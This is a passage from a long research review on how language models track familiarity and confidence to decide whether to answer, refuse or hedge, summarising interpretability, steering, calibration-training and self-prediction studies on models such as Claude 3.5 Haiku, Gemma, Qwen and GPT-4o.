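Several interventions had the effects expected from the graph. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt didn't cause a refusal, although the graph suggests it might. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

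Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The circuit is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can work this way, but it doesn't show how often the model does.

### A familiar researcher and the wrong paper

Lindsey and colleagues then looked at a mistake the model made without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the study, it responded that it couldn't confidently name one.

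In the Batson prompt, the "known answer" features were inactive. Activating them suppressed the "can't answer" features and made the model invent a paper. In the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Strongly suppressing them made the model refuse.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that such errors can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy case is slightly different because the model had evidently connected him with deep learning, which made its guess plausible, but it failed to link him correctly to a paper. A single wrong answer can't show whether the model had never stored a correct link or had stored one and failed to recall it.

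Either way, "known answer" is too strong a label for these features. If they tracked whether the model could answer this particular question, they should have been inactive. Their behaviour better fits a familiarity signal, in which a moderately familiar name produces moderate activity.

A model that relied on such a signal would also make the opposite mistake of declining to answer a question about an obscure name when it has memorised the one fact the user wants. Neither study tested for this, although Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities about which the model got exactly one fact right, and these would have been useful for such a test.

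### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Two larger experiments measured how far familiarity differs from knowledge. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models, with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters, to identify 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 with invented names, in one sentence each. Probes of the models' activations separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. They separated famous names from obscure real ones equally well, so odd-looking invented names can't explain the result. *PhantomBench* (2026) similarly reports that models behave much the same way towards nonexistent concepts as towards rare real ones.

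The models' answers about the famous athletes were much less accurate than this near-perfect recognition. Brzezinka drew five answers for each name and counted the athletes for whom all five were correct.

| Model | Strict grading (of 42) | Lenient grading (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then added a title that the athlete never won. The strict grader also marked down some answers only because they were cut short, so the lenient figures are probably fairer. Even under lenient grading, the smallest model reliably described only 6 of the 42 athletes, although its activations distinguished all or nearly all of them from invented names. Brzezinka tried to predict which famous athletes a model would describe correctly, but the results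 were inconsistent, and 42 names are too few to tell whether such predictions work.

Across all 2,520 answers, the models refused twice and hedged once. They had a very clear familiarity signal, but it almost never led to a refusal. This supports the view that pretraining produces the signal and later training has to connect it to "I don't know".

The second experiment tested what happens when developers try to make that connection. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divided a model's errors into two kinds. If a model wrongly completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is drawing on a real association between Obama and Chicago. If it says that the unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it is only guessing a likely city.

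To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B gave 1,406 associated errors, 7,381 unassociated errors and 3,506 correct answers. Probes could tell unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but for associated errors the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.69. The subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, identified unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did (0.87), but was no better than chance for associated ones (0.48).

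Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions that it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. So it was no more likely to refuse when it was about to make an error about a familiar subject than when it was about to be right. When trained on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

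Some of this overlap follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined their categories, because associated errors had to depend on the name about as strongly as correct answers did. But the classification didn't use the refusal results, which are what matter in practice. Those results suggest that the standard method of labelling a model's errors with "I don't know" works mainly for unfamiliar subjects, even when the labels are accurate.

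### Whether refusing or answering comes first

Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to answer unless something suppresses the refusal. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Kazei asked the model 296 questions about facts from before its training cutoff and 488 questions that were mostly about later events. Of the 784 questions, the model answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147. All the refusals were in the second group. The first group included 153 questions about obscure facts, and the model refused none of these and got 102 wrong.

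Kazei concludes that this model answers by default, and that refusal is a special state which the cutoff seems to trigger. The refusals look partly like the result of a fixed rule about dates, since nearly every question in the later group named a year and the refusals almost always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". But the year can't be the whole explanation, because the model attempted most of the later questions. Among the later questions it failed to answer correctly, a probe of its activations predicted which ones it would refuse 9.6 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier that used the question alone.

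Kazei took these measurements in the final layer, just before the first word of the reply, so the probe may mostly have detected that the model was about to write "As". The steering results fit this interpretation, because steering mainly changed how the reply began and had little effect on what the model could recall. When Kazei pushed the activations towards refusal on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, up to 100% of the replies opened with typical words of refusal, but only 30% went on to refuse, and the rest went on to answer. Pushing the activations away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct.

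The three main studies examined different parts of the process:

| Model and study | Where the researchers looked | Behaviour without intervention | Main effect of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (Ferrando and colleagues) | The name, in the middle layers | Refused some questions about unknown entities | Adding the "unknown" feature caused almost 100% refusal |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Features across the network, for a few prompts | Refused for Batkin and Batson, but not for Karpathy | Activating "known answer" features caused invented answers |
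| Qwen3-1.7B (Kazei) | The end of the prompt, in the final layer | Refused 147 of the 549 questions it didn't answer correctly | Adding the refusal direction changed the opening words |

Kazei's main internal evidence is that a sparse autoencoder contained clear features for refusing but none for making things up. That autoencoder came from the base model and captured only about half of the variation in the activations. It also covered only the final layer, whereas Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the middle layers. Qwen could have a familiarity signal, or even a very easily suppressed default refusal, that this search missed.

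Kazei also cites Ferrando and colleagues as evidence that Gemma 2, like Claude, refuses by default, but their results don't establish this. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B confidently gave a birthplace for Leo Barnhorst, a player it didn't know, and adding the known feature hardly reduced its refusals. The model may instead answer by default, with the unknown feature triggering refusals, which would explain these results at least as well.

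Kazei suggests that post-training, the stages after pretraining, decides which response is the default. Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B all answered 30–32% of the questions correctly, but they refused at very different rates. Llama refused 475 of the 487 later questions that it failed to answer correctly, Qwen refused 147 of 393, and Gemma's rate was in between. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent stage in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. However, Ferrando and colleagues point out that the Gemma 2 report mentions data that encourage refusals. Kazei acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate post-training, because the three models also differ in their pretraining and design, and proposes changing the training recipe within a single model family.

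Two other experiments together make it likely that post-training determines what a model does when a question is unfamiliar. Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed Batkin's sport when continuing plain text but refused in the chat format, even though its weights were the same. Its default refusal is therefore part of the assistant role, which post-training creates. Kang and colleagues varied only the labels on unfamiliar trivia questions, and their models learned to guess or refuse depending on those labels.

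Training could produce a refusal that is on by default until familiarity suppresses it, or one that is off until unfamiliarity triggers it. A model's replies to famous and invented names don't show which mechanism it uses, because both lead to the same replies. If a question activates neither signal, perhaps because it contains no name, a model with the first mechanism would decline and a model with the second would answer.

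## Whether confidence drives abstention and hedging

A familiar name doesn't guarantee a known answer, and many questions contain no name. A more direct guide to whether a model knows the answer would be how clearly one answer stands out from the alternatives. Language models compute something like this whenever they answer, because they give each possible next token a probability. In a question with four options, one stands out clearly if it receives 90% of the probability, but not if each receives about 25%.

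These probabilities often predict accuracy, but that doesn't show that the model uses them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used a four-phase study to test whether the probabilities affect the decision to abstain.

### Measuring confidence before allowing abstention

Kumaran and colleagues took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions, and made them multiple choice by adding three wrong answers written by a language model. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They also tried Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it abstained only 4% of the time, so the results apply to models that abstain fairly readily.

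In phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They set the constant using 1,000 other questions so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible. For GPT-4o, the constant was 4.1, which means the original probabilities were much too extreme.

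Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although all of them did, and told the model to choose 5 if it didn't see a clearly correct one. Choosing 5 was therefore closer to "none of these" than to "I don't know", but an unsure model has a reason to choose it under either reading.

Because the confidence scores came from phase 1, the option to abstain couldn't have influenced them. Kumaran and colleagues used them to predict abstention in phase 2 with a logistic rule:

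*P*(abstain) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* + *bC*)</sup>)

Here *C* is confidence, *a* is the intercept and *b* is the slope, which is negative if confident models abstain less. Suppose *a* is 4 and *b* is −8. The threshold, where abstaining and answering are equally likely, is then 4/8, or 0.5. At a confidence of 0.3, *a* + *bC* is 1.6 and the chance of abstaining is 83%. At 0.7, it is −1.6 and the chance is 17%. Doubling *a* and *b* would leave the threshold at 0.5 but make the switch from abstaining to answering sharper, with a 96% chance of abstaining at 0.3.

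GPT-4o's fitted slope was −4.87, so its chance of abstaining fell gradually as confidence rose rather than dropping at a sharp cutoff. Around the middle of the curve, raising confidence by 0.1 lowered that chance by about 12 percentage points. The threshold is less certain. Kumaran and colleagues put it at 77%, which matches their fit with every predictor included, but their coefficients for confidence alone imply 56%.

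### Confidence against its rivals

A model could also abstain by following a fixed rule about topics or wording, so Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with three other predictors of abstention. The table gives each predictor's pseudo-*R*² for GPT-4o, which measures how much the predictor improves on assuming the average abstention rate for every question.

| Predictor | What it measures | Pseudo-*R*² by itself |
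|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Scaled probability of the option chosen in phase 1 | 0.106 |
| Question difficulty | GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options reordered | 0.019 |
| Sentence embeddings | Topic and wording, summarised in ten numbers | 0.017 |
| Retrieval score | How closely Wikipedia text matched the question | 0.005 |

In a regression with all the predictors, the standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of any other. This is good evidence against a simple rule about topics but weaker evidence against subtler ones, because the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the embeddings and the Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions. The regression also left most of the variation in GPT-4o's abstention unexplained (pseudo-*R*² = 0.106).

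Kumaran and colleagues treat the difficulty score, one of the rival predictors, as a property of the question. But the score is based on GPT-4o's accuracy over repeated attempts, so it also measures what the model knows. It hardly predicted which questions GPT-4o declined. Reordering the options changed both the model's confidence and its accuracy, so confidence on a single attempt partly reflects the order of the options. GPT-4o's abstention seems to have followed this single-attempt confidence more closely than it followed what the model could reliably answer.

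The gain in accuracy was correspondingly small. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. If its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was the same in both conditions, it got about 60% of the declined questions right when it had to answer them.

### Steering Gemma towards answering or abstaining

A correlation between confidence and abstention could arise because some third factor affects both. For phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, whose internals are open to researchers. They started with questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the phase 2 format and calculated a margin for each:

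*m* = (probability of the best real option) − (probability of option 5)

They subtracted Gemma's average activations on 25 low-margin questions from its average activations on 25 high-margin questions to get a "high-confidence" vector, and reversed it to get a "low-confidence" one. They then scaled the vectors to between 1.5% and 6% of the size of the activations and added them to the activations while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

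Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest low-confidence steering raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the high-confidence steering, which is consistent with steering towards confidence making the model attempt questions it was less likely to get right.

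The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of steering's effect came through each of two pathways. Steering might redistribute confidence, moving probability from option 5 to the real options, or it might change the policy, meaning how readily Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence. They attributed 67% of the effect to redistributed confidence and 26% to the policy. The first figure was 71% when they also controlled for question difficulty.

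### Whether the vectors carry confidence or the decision

The margin used to build the vectors already compares answering with abstaining. The vectors might therefore represent something like "choose a real option rather than abstain", and adding one would then change abstention whether or not confidence normally affects it.

The mediation analysis has the same weakness. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so moving probability away from option 5 is almost the same as deciding to answer. The 67% figure shows that steering worked by changing the probabilities of the options, but not that a judgement about the answer came first.

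The design limits the problem somewhat. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the vector doesn't simply contrast answered questions with declined ones. The two groups also differed more in the average probability of the best option (0.64 against 0.29) than in that of option 5 (0.12 against 0.27). Kumaran and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that researchers should derive a steering vector from the setting in which they will use it. But a vector built from phase 1, when there was no option 5, would allow a much cleaner test. If it changed abstention in phase 2, the objection would be much weaker.

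Another of their analyses partly fills this gap. They recorded Gemma's activations in phase 1, just before it answered, and used them to predict whether it would abstain in phase 2. The scaled probabilities and Gemma's confidence ratings together predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.72. After they controlled for both, the activations still predicted the remaining differences in abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Gemma's later abstention was therefore partly predictable from its activations before it had the option to abstain, which a vector for choosing option 5 can't explain.

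However, it isn't clear that this state is confidence. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and the information it detected beyond the two confidence measures predicted abstention at about chance (0.51). Kumaran and colleagues don't settle what the extra information is. It may reflect how well any of the options seemed to fit, since the phase 2 prompt asked the model to look for that.

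### Telling the models how sure to be

In phase 4, the researchers kept the questions the same and varied the confidence threshold for answering. The prompt asked the model to estimate silently, from 0 to 100, the probability that its answer was right, and to answer if the estimate exceeded a threshold *T*. Otherwise, the model was to choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for help. *T* ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

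For each model, the fitted rule gives the instructed threshold at which answering and abstaining are equally likely:

*T*<sub>50</sub> = shift + scale × confidence

A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. GPT-4o had a shift of −97.6 and a scale of 1.80. When its measured confidence was 80%, its even point was therefore 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46%, meaning that it abstained half the time when the instructions required only 46% confidence.

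| Model | Accuracy without abstention | Abstained in phase 2 | Accuracy on the rest | Scale in phase 4 | Even point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 1.80 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 0.66 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 1.05 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 1.49 | 67% |

(The accuracy on the remaining questions follows from the published shares of correct and incorrect answers.)

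DeepSeek came closest to following the instruction as written. In GPT-4o, confidence and the instructed threshold had about equal influence, with standardised effects of 1.09 and 1.03. But each ten-point increase in the threshold raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

The evidence is weaker for Gemma, which matters because Gemma is the model that Kumaran and colleagues steered. With the prompt they had used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They then generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. With that prompt, adding confidence to a regression that contained only the threshold raised the pseudo-*R*² only from 0.342 to 0.368. For GPT-4o, it rose from 0.105 to 0.241. Gemma's confidence had some effect under these instructions, but the threshold accounted for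 most of the variation that the regression explained.

The models' stated confidence also predicted abstention. After phase 1, the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the scaled probabilities. Yet in all four models the ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. Abstention can therefore depend on an internal evaluation that carries very little information about whether the answer is right.

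### Passing a question to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests whether models use their own confidence, without asking them to abstain or describe themselves. In its Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate. The prompt shows how well the teammate did on earlier questions. A model that can use its own confidence should keep the questions it is likely to get right and pass the rest to the teammate.

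Ackerman had already tested 17 models on the same questions, so he could compare their decisions with their earlier performance. He used partial correlations to remove the influence of features such as topic, length and rated difficulty. The correlation between having answered correctly and choosing to answer in the game was never above 0.3. Many of the positive correlations were statistically significant, but few models had a significant one on all four question sets.

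A model could use its confidence well and still do poorly when judged by correctness, if that confidence were unreliable. Ackerman therefore also used entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options, for the models whose probabilities were available. Entropy's correlation with the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Cues in the questions were often as influential as correctness or entropy, and sometimes misleading. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

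Reluctance to delegate accounts for some of the weakness. Some models rarely deferred even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were biased towards answering in almost every test. When the models chose to answer, they also gave a different answer from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team did better than its stronger member would have done alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

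Newer models generally did better, and the most recent one Ackerman tested dates from August 2025, so these figures may understate what current systems can do. The figures still fit the four-phase study's results fairly well. In both experiments, confidence affected the decision, but so did the model's general willingness to answer.

### When a model computes its stated confidence

Hedging raises a different problem because a model can answer before it expresses any doubt. When a user asks how sure it is, the model might work out a rating at that point by rereading the question and answer, or it might retrieve an evaluation it made while producing the answer.

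Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, with trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request to rate the answer. The model's activations at the line break depend only on the text up to that point, so they can't reflect the request. If they contain a confidence signal that affects the later rating, the model must have computed it without being asked.

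Steering at the line break changed the confidence rating, with the largest effect in layers 21–25. Steering at the colon just before the rating also changed it, but in layers 30–35. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect. This order suggests that the signal forms just after the answer and, in later layers, reaches the position where the model states its confidence.

The line-break activations carried something about confidence, in addition to any record of the answer that the model could then judge. The researchers tested this by swapping activations between questions. Putting the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the confidence rating, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had much less effect.

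Kumaran and colleagues also traced the information's route by blocking attention between particular tokens. With a very short prompt, preventing the final colon from attending to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference. They suggest that the information travelled through the many tokens in between, which is plausible but harder to verify.

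The stored signal contains more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. However, Gemma's ratings were slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers than the average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Steering the last token before the answer had no effect on the rating here, but it strongly affected abstention in the four-phase study. Differences between the tasks may explain this apparent conflict. In multiple choice, the model can compare the options before it commits to one, and it has to decide whether to abstain at that point. With an open question, the model has no answer to evaluate until it has written one. Abstention and hedging may therefore depend on different internal states, and a model could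 be good at one and poor at the other.

The researchers found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and similar results in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In all these experiments they prompted the models for ratings, so the results don't establish whether the same signal produces a spontaneous "probably" or "I think" in an ordinary reply. They also didn't change what the models knew, so the stored evaluation could still depend partly on how familiar the question or answer seemed.

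### What calibration training changes

If a model already has such a signal, training might improve its hedging without teaching it much. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to state a confidence *p* between 0 and 1 after its answer. The reward was 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one.

If a model states confidence *p* and its probability of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. Overstating or understating confidence therefore lowers the expected reward. For a model with a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.09 if it states 0.3 and −0.27 if it states 0.9.

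| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Calibration error | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 | 88.6% | 3.9% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A model could greatly reduce this error just by lowering every rating, so the correlation between its confidence and the share of repeated attempts it got right is more informative. That correlation rose from 0.18 before training to 0.52 after, so the model's hedging followed what it knew much more closely.

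Part of the improvement could come from learning which kinds of question are hard, because the five test datasets varied widely in difficulty. But within each dataset, the trained model's average confidence was 0.16 to 0.36 higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so it had learned more than which dataset a question came from. It could still have relied on features of individual questions. Training also lowered its confidence somewhat in general. On TriviaQA, where it got 68% of the questions right, its confidence averaged only 0.55 even on its correct answers.

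Guo and colleagues then examined what training had changed inside the model. They compared the probabilities that the original and trained versions assigned to each token of a response, and found that the change was concentrated on the digit expressing confidence, with the reasoning before it largely unaffected. They also decoded the likely rating from each layer. The original model ended with high ratings for both right and wrong answers, while the later layers of the trained model shifted the ratings for many wrong answers towards the low end.

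Guo and colleagues compared the two models more broadly using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same examples. A score of 1 means the arrangements are identical. At the confidence digit, the score stayed close to 1 in every layer. They conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had and connected it better to the model's words. The evidence supports this but is not conclusive, because a small change in the activations can greatly affect a single output token without altering the overall arrangement.

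In a second form of training, the model learned to insert a marker of uncertainty while it was still reasoning. A right answer earned a reward of 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected reward when the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%.

This training changed the late layers much more, even though the model's weights moved by a similar amount. After training, the marker appeared in about 82% of wrong responses, up from 46%, but also in 36% of right ones, up from 3%. (These rates are derived from the published averages.) The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the original model often failed to state a final answer. Still, the model seems to have learned to express doubt more often as well as more usefully.

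### Registering a problem and answering anyway

Guo and colleagues' original model rated most of its wrong answers highly, so its ratings revealed little about whatever it had registered internally. A similar gap appears in reasoning models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems that lack something needed for a solution. In one problem, the models had to evaluate an expression containing the undefined symbol ⊗. The prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

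On 284 such problems, the models abstained between 17% and 54% of the time. In some failures, they invented the missing information and gave an answer. In others, they kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, often after noting that something was missing.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an immediate answer. When a model had been repeating itself, it replied "I don't know" more than half the time. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were often correct. These explanations are weaker evidence, because the models could tell from the request that the problem had no answer.

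They then trained probes on the models' activations during reasoning to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80% accuracy by the end. With equal numbers of each kind of problem, a probe with 80% accuracy must correctly classify at least 60% of the unanswerable ones, a larger share than any of the five models declined to answer. But the probes may partly have been detecting doubts that the models had already written down.

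The models' confidence in "I don't know" may explain the gap. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning, the models gave that reply with less confidence on problems where they later failed to abstain than on those where they did abstain. The signal to abstain may have been present but too weak to outweigh the tendency to answer. We would expect this from a model with a high threshold for abstaining, even if it was aware of the problem.

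When a probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, Liu and colleagues inserted a warning that information might be missing and a strict instruction to stop and say "I don't know" if it was. Abstention rose from 17% to 61% in the weakest model and from 54% to 78% in the strongest, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

The instruction probably accounts for much of this gain, but its timing also mattered. In one 7-billion-parameter model, abstention reached 74% when the probe triggered the instruction, but only 42% when the trigger was the model's own "I don't know" during an interruption. Accuracy on answerable problems was about the same in both cases. The activations therefore contained information about missing conditions that didn't reliably appear in the model's answers, even when it was asked to answer immediately.

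## Whether a model knows more about its own accuracy than an outsider does

A signal inside a model can predict whether its answer will be right, and can affect whether it answers at all, even if an outsider could work out the same information from the question. By the standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model has privileged access only if it judges its own state better than another model with the same external information does, so tests of privileged access need to compare the two.

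### Training a model to predict "I know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early version of this comparison at Anthropic. They trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question, called P(IK) for "I know", before writing an answer. Each model first answered every training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The loss is lowest when the estimate equals the share of right answers, two thirds in this case. They added an extra output to the network to produce the estimate and trained it together with the rest of the model.

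After training on TriviaQA, a 52-billion-parameter model separated new trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. With no further training, its AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. Its estimates of how likely it was to answer correctly also rose when the prompt included a relevant Wikipedia article.

Kadavath and colleagues point out that such a model might be learning how hard a question is in general. To check, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining data. In the TriviaQA test set, A alone answered 650 questions correctly and B alone answered 826. On the questions only A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.46 for A and 0.41 for B. On the questions only B got right, it was 0.41 for A and 0.48 for B.

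General difficulty can't explain this pattern, because A's estimates were higher on one set of questions and B's were higher on the other. But the differences are small, and each model had been trained on its own results, so it could just have learned which topics it does well on.

A second experiment removed that advantage by training each model on both sets of results. B learned to predict B's accuracy better than A did (AUROC 0.872 versus 0.846), while the two models predicted A's accuracy equally well (0.863). Kadavath and colleagues call these results mixed but encouraging.

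### The problem of shared difficulty

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Both know 40 of the answers, neither knows another 40, and each knows 10 that the other doesn't. An outsider that sees only the difficulty the models share can correctly predict whether each model knows the answer to the first 80 questions, but has to guess on the other 20. It would get about half of those right, for an overall accuracy of about 90% on either model. Its AUROC would be 0.98, so perfect self-knowledge could add only 0.02.

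| Predictor | Right on all 100 questions | Right on the 20 where the models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only shared difficulty and guesses on the rest | 90% | 50% |
| Assumes the target knows whatever the other model knows | 80% | 0% |
| Sees exactly what the target knows | 100% | 100% |

An ordinary test set can therefore hide a large difference between a model that knows itself and an outsider that doesn't.

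Different models often find the same problems difficult. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) rewrote mathematics problems in seven ways, such as reordering the information or translating it into Chinese, and measured how often a model's answers disagreed. They compared this inconsistency with the share of other models that got the problem wrong. The average rank correlation was 0.56 on one set of problems and 0.53 on another. Among problems the model had solved, it was still 0.55 and 0.42, so one model's inconsistency helps predict where others will fail even on problems it gets right itself.

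### How much the question alone reveals

The sceptical case starts from evidence that an outsider needs little information to predict a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly, using only the question. They used sBERT, a small model with 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a list of numbers summarising its meaning. They then trained a classifier to predict Llama's success from those numbers.

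Its score is the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. sBERT stores few facts and never sees Llama's activations, so the classifier has to rely on features such as the question's topic or format. Seo and colleagues estimate what Llama's own state contributes by subtraction:

model-side contribution ≈ (score of a probe on Llama's activations) − AQE

The table gives AUROCs for two datasets. In the "new subjects" versions, the test questions come from subject areas absent from the classifiers' training data.

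| Dataset | AQE | Probe on Llama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Explain (longer answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

On the original ParaRel questions, an outsider with almost no knowledge predicted whether Llama would answer correctly nearly as well as a probe with full access to Llama's activations. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the difference was only 0.03. Llama's accuracy varied greatly between subject areas, so recognising the area was often enough to predict its success.

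Errors in the dataset made this easier. ParaRel lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, for example, so the answer "mathematics" counts as wrong. Such errors let a classifier score well by predicting failure whenever a question asks for someone's field of work.

With new subjects, the probe's score on ParaRel fell sharply, but its advantage over sBERT doubled. Llama's activations therefore contained information about its accuracy that sBERT could not extract from the question.

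The subtraction gives only a rough estimate of how much the model's internal signals contribute. A rare name is visible in the question and probably also produces a weak familiarity signal inside the model. The method counts any such overlap as coming from the question, which would make the model's contribution look too small. But sBERT may miss information in the question that a more knowledgeable outsider could use, which would make the contribution look too large. Using an outsider as capable as the target model avoids this second problem.

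### Other models as predictors

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used capable models as the outsiders. They graded models' answers to MMLU questions and fine-tuned other models to predict which answers would be right. Every predictor for a given model learned from the same record of that model's right and wrong answers. In the "answerless" version, the predictor saw only the question.

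The table shows answerless results for two pairs of models, together with Kadavath and colleagues' crossed experiment, which had a similar design.

| Target model | AUROC when it predicts itself | AUROC when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath's model A | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Kadavath's model B | 0.872 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 |
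| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.703 |

Xiao and colleagues found no systematic advantage for self-prediction here or in their other comparisons. Averaging over both targets in a pair largely cancels out differences in general ability, and self-prediction is then slightly ahead in all three pairs, by 0.009 to 0.013. The MMLU experiments used about 3,500 test questions, so differences this small could be due to chance, but shared difficulty would also keep a real advantage small.

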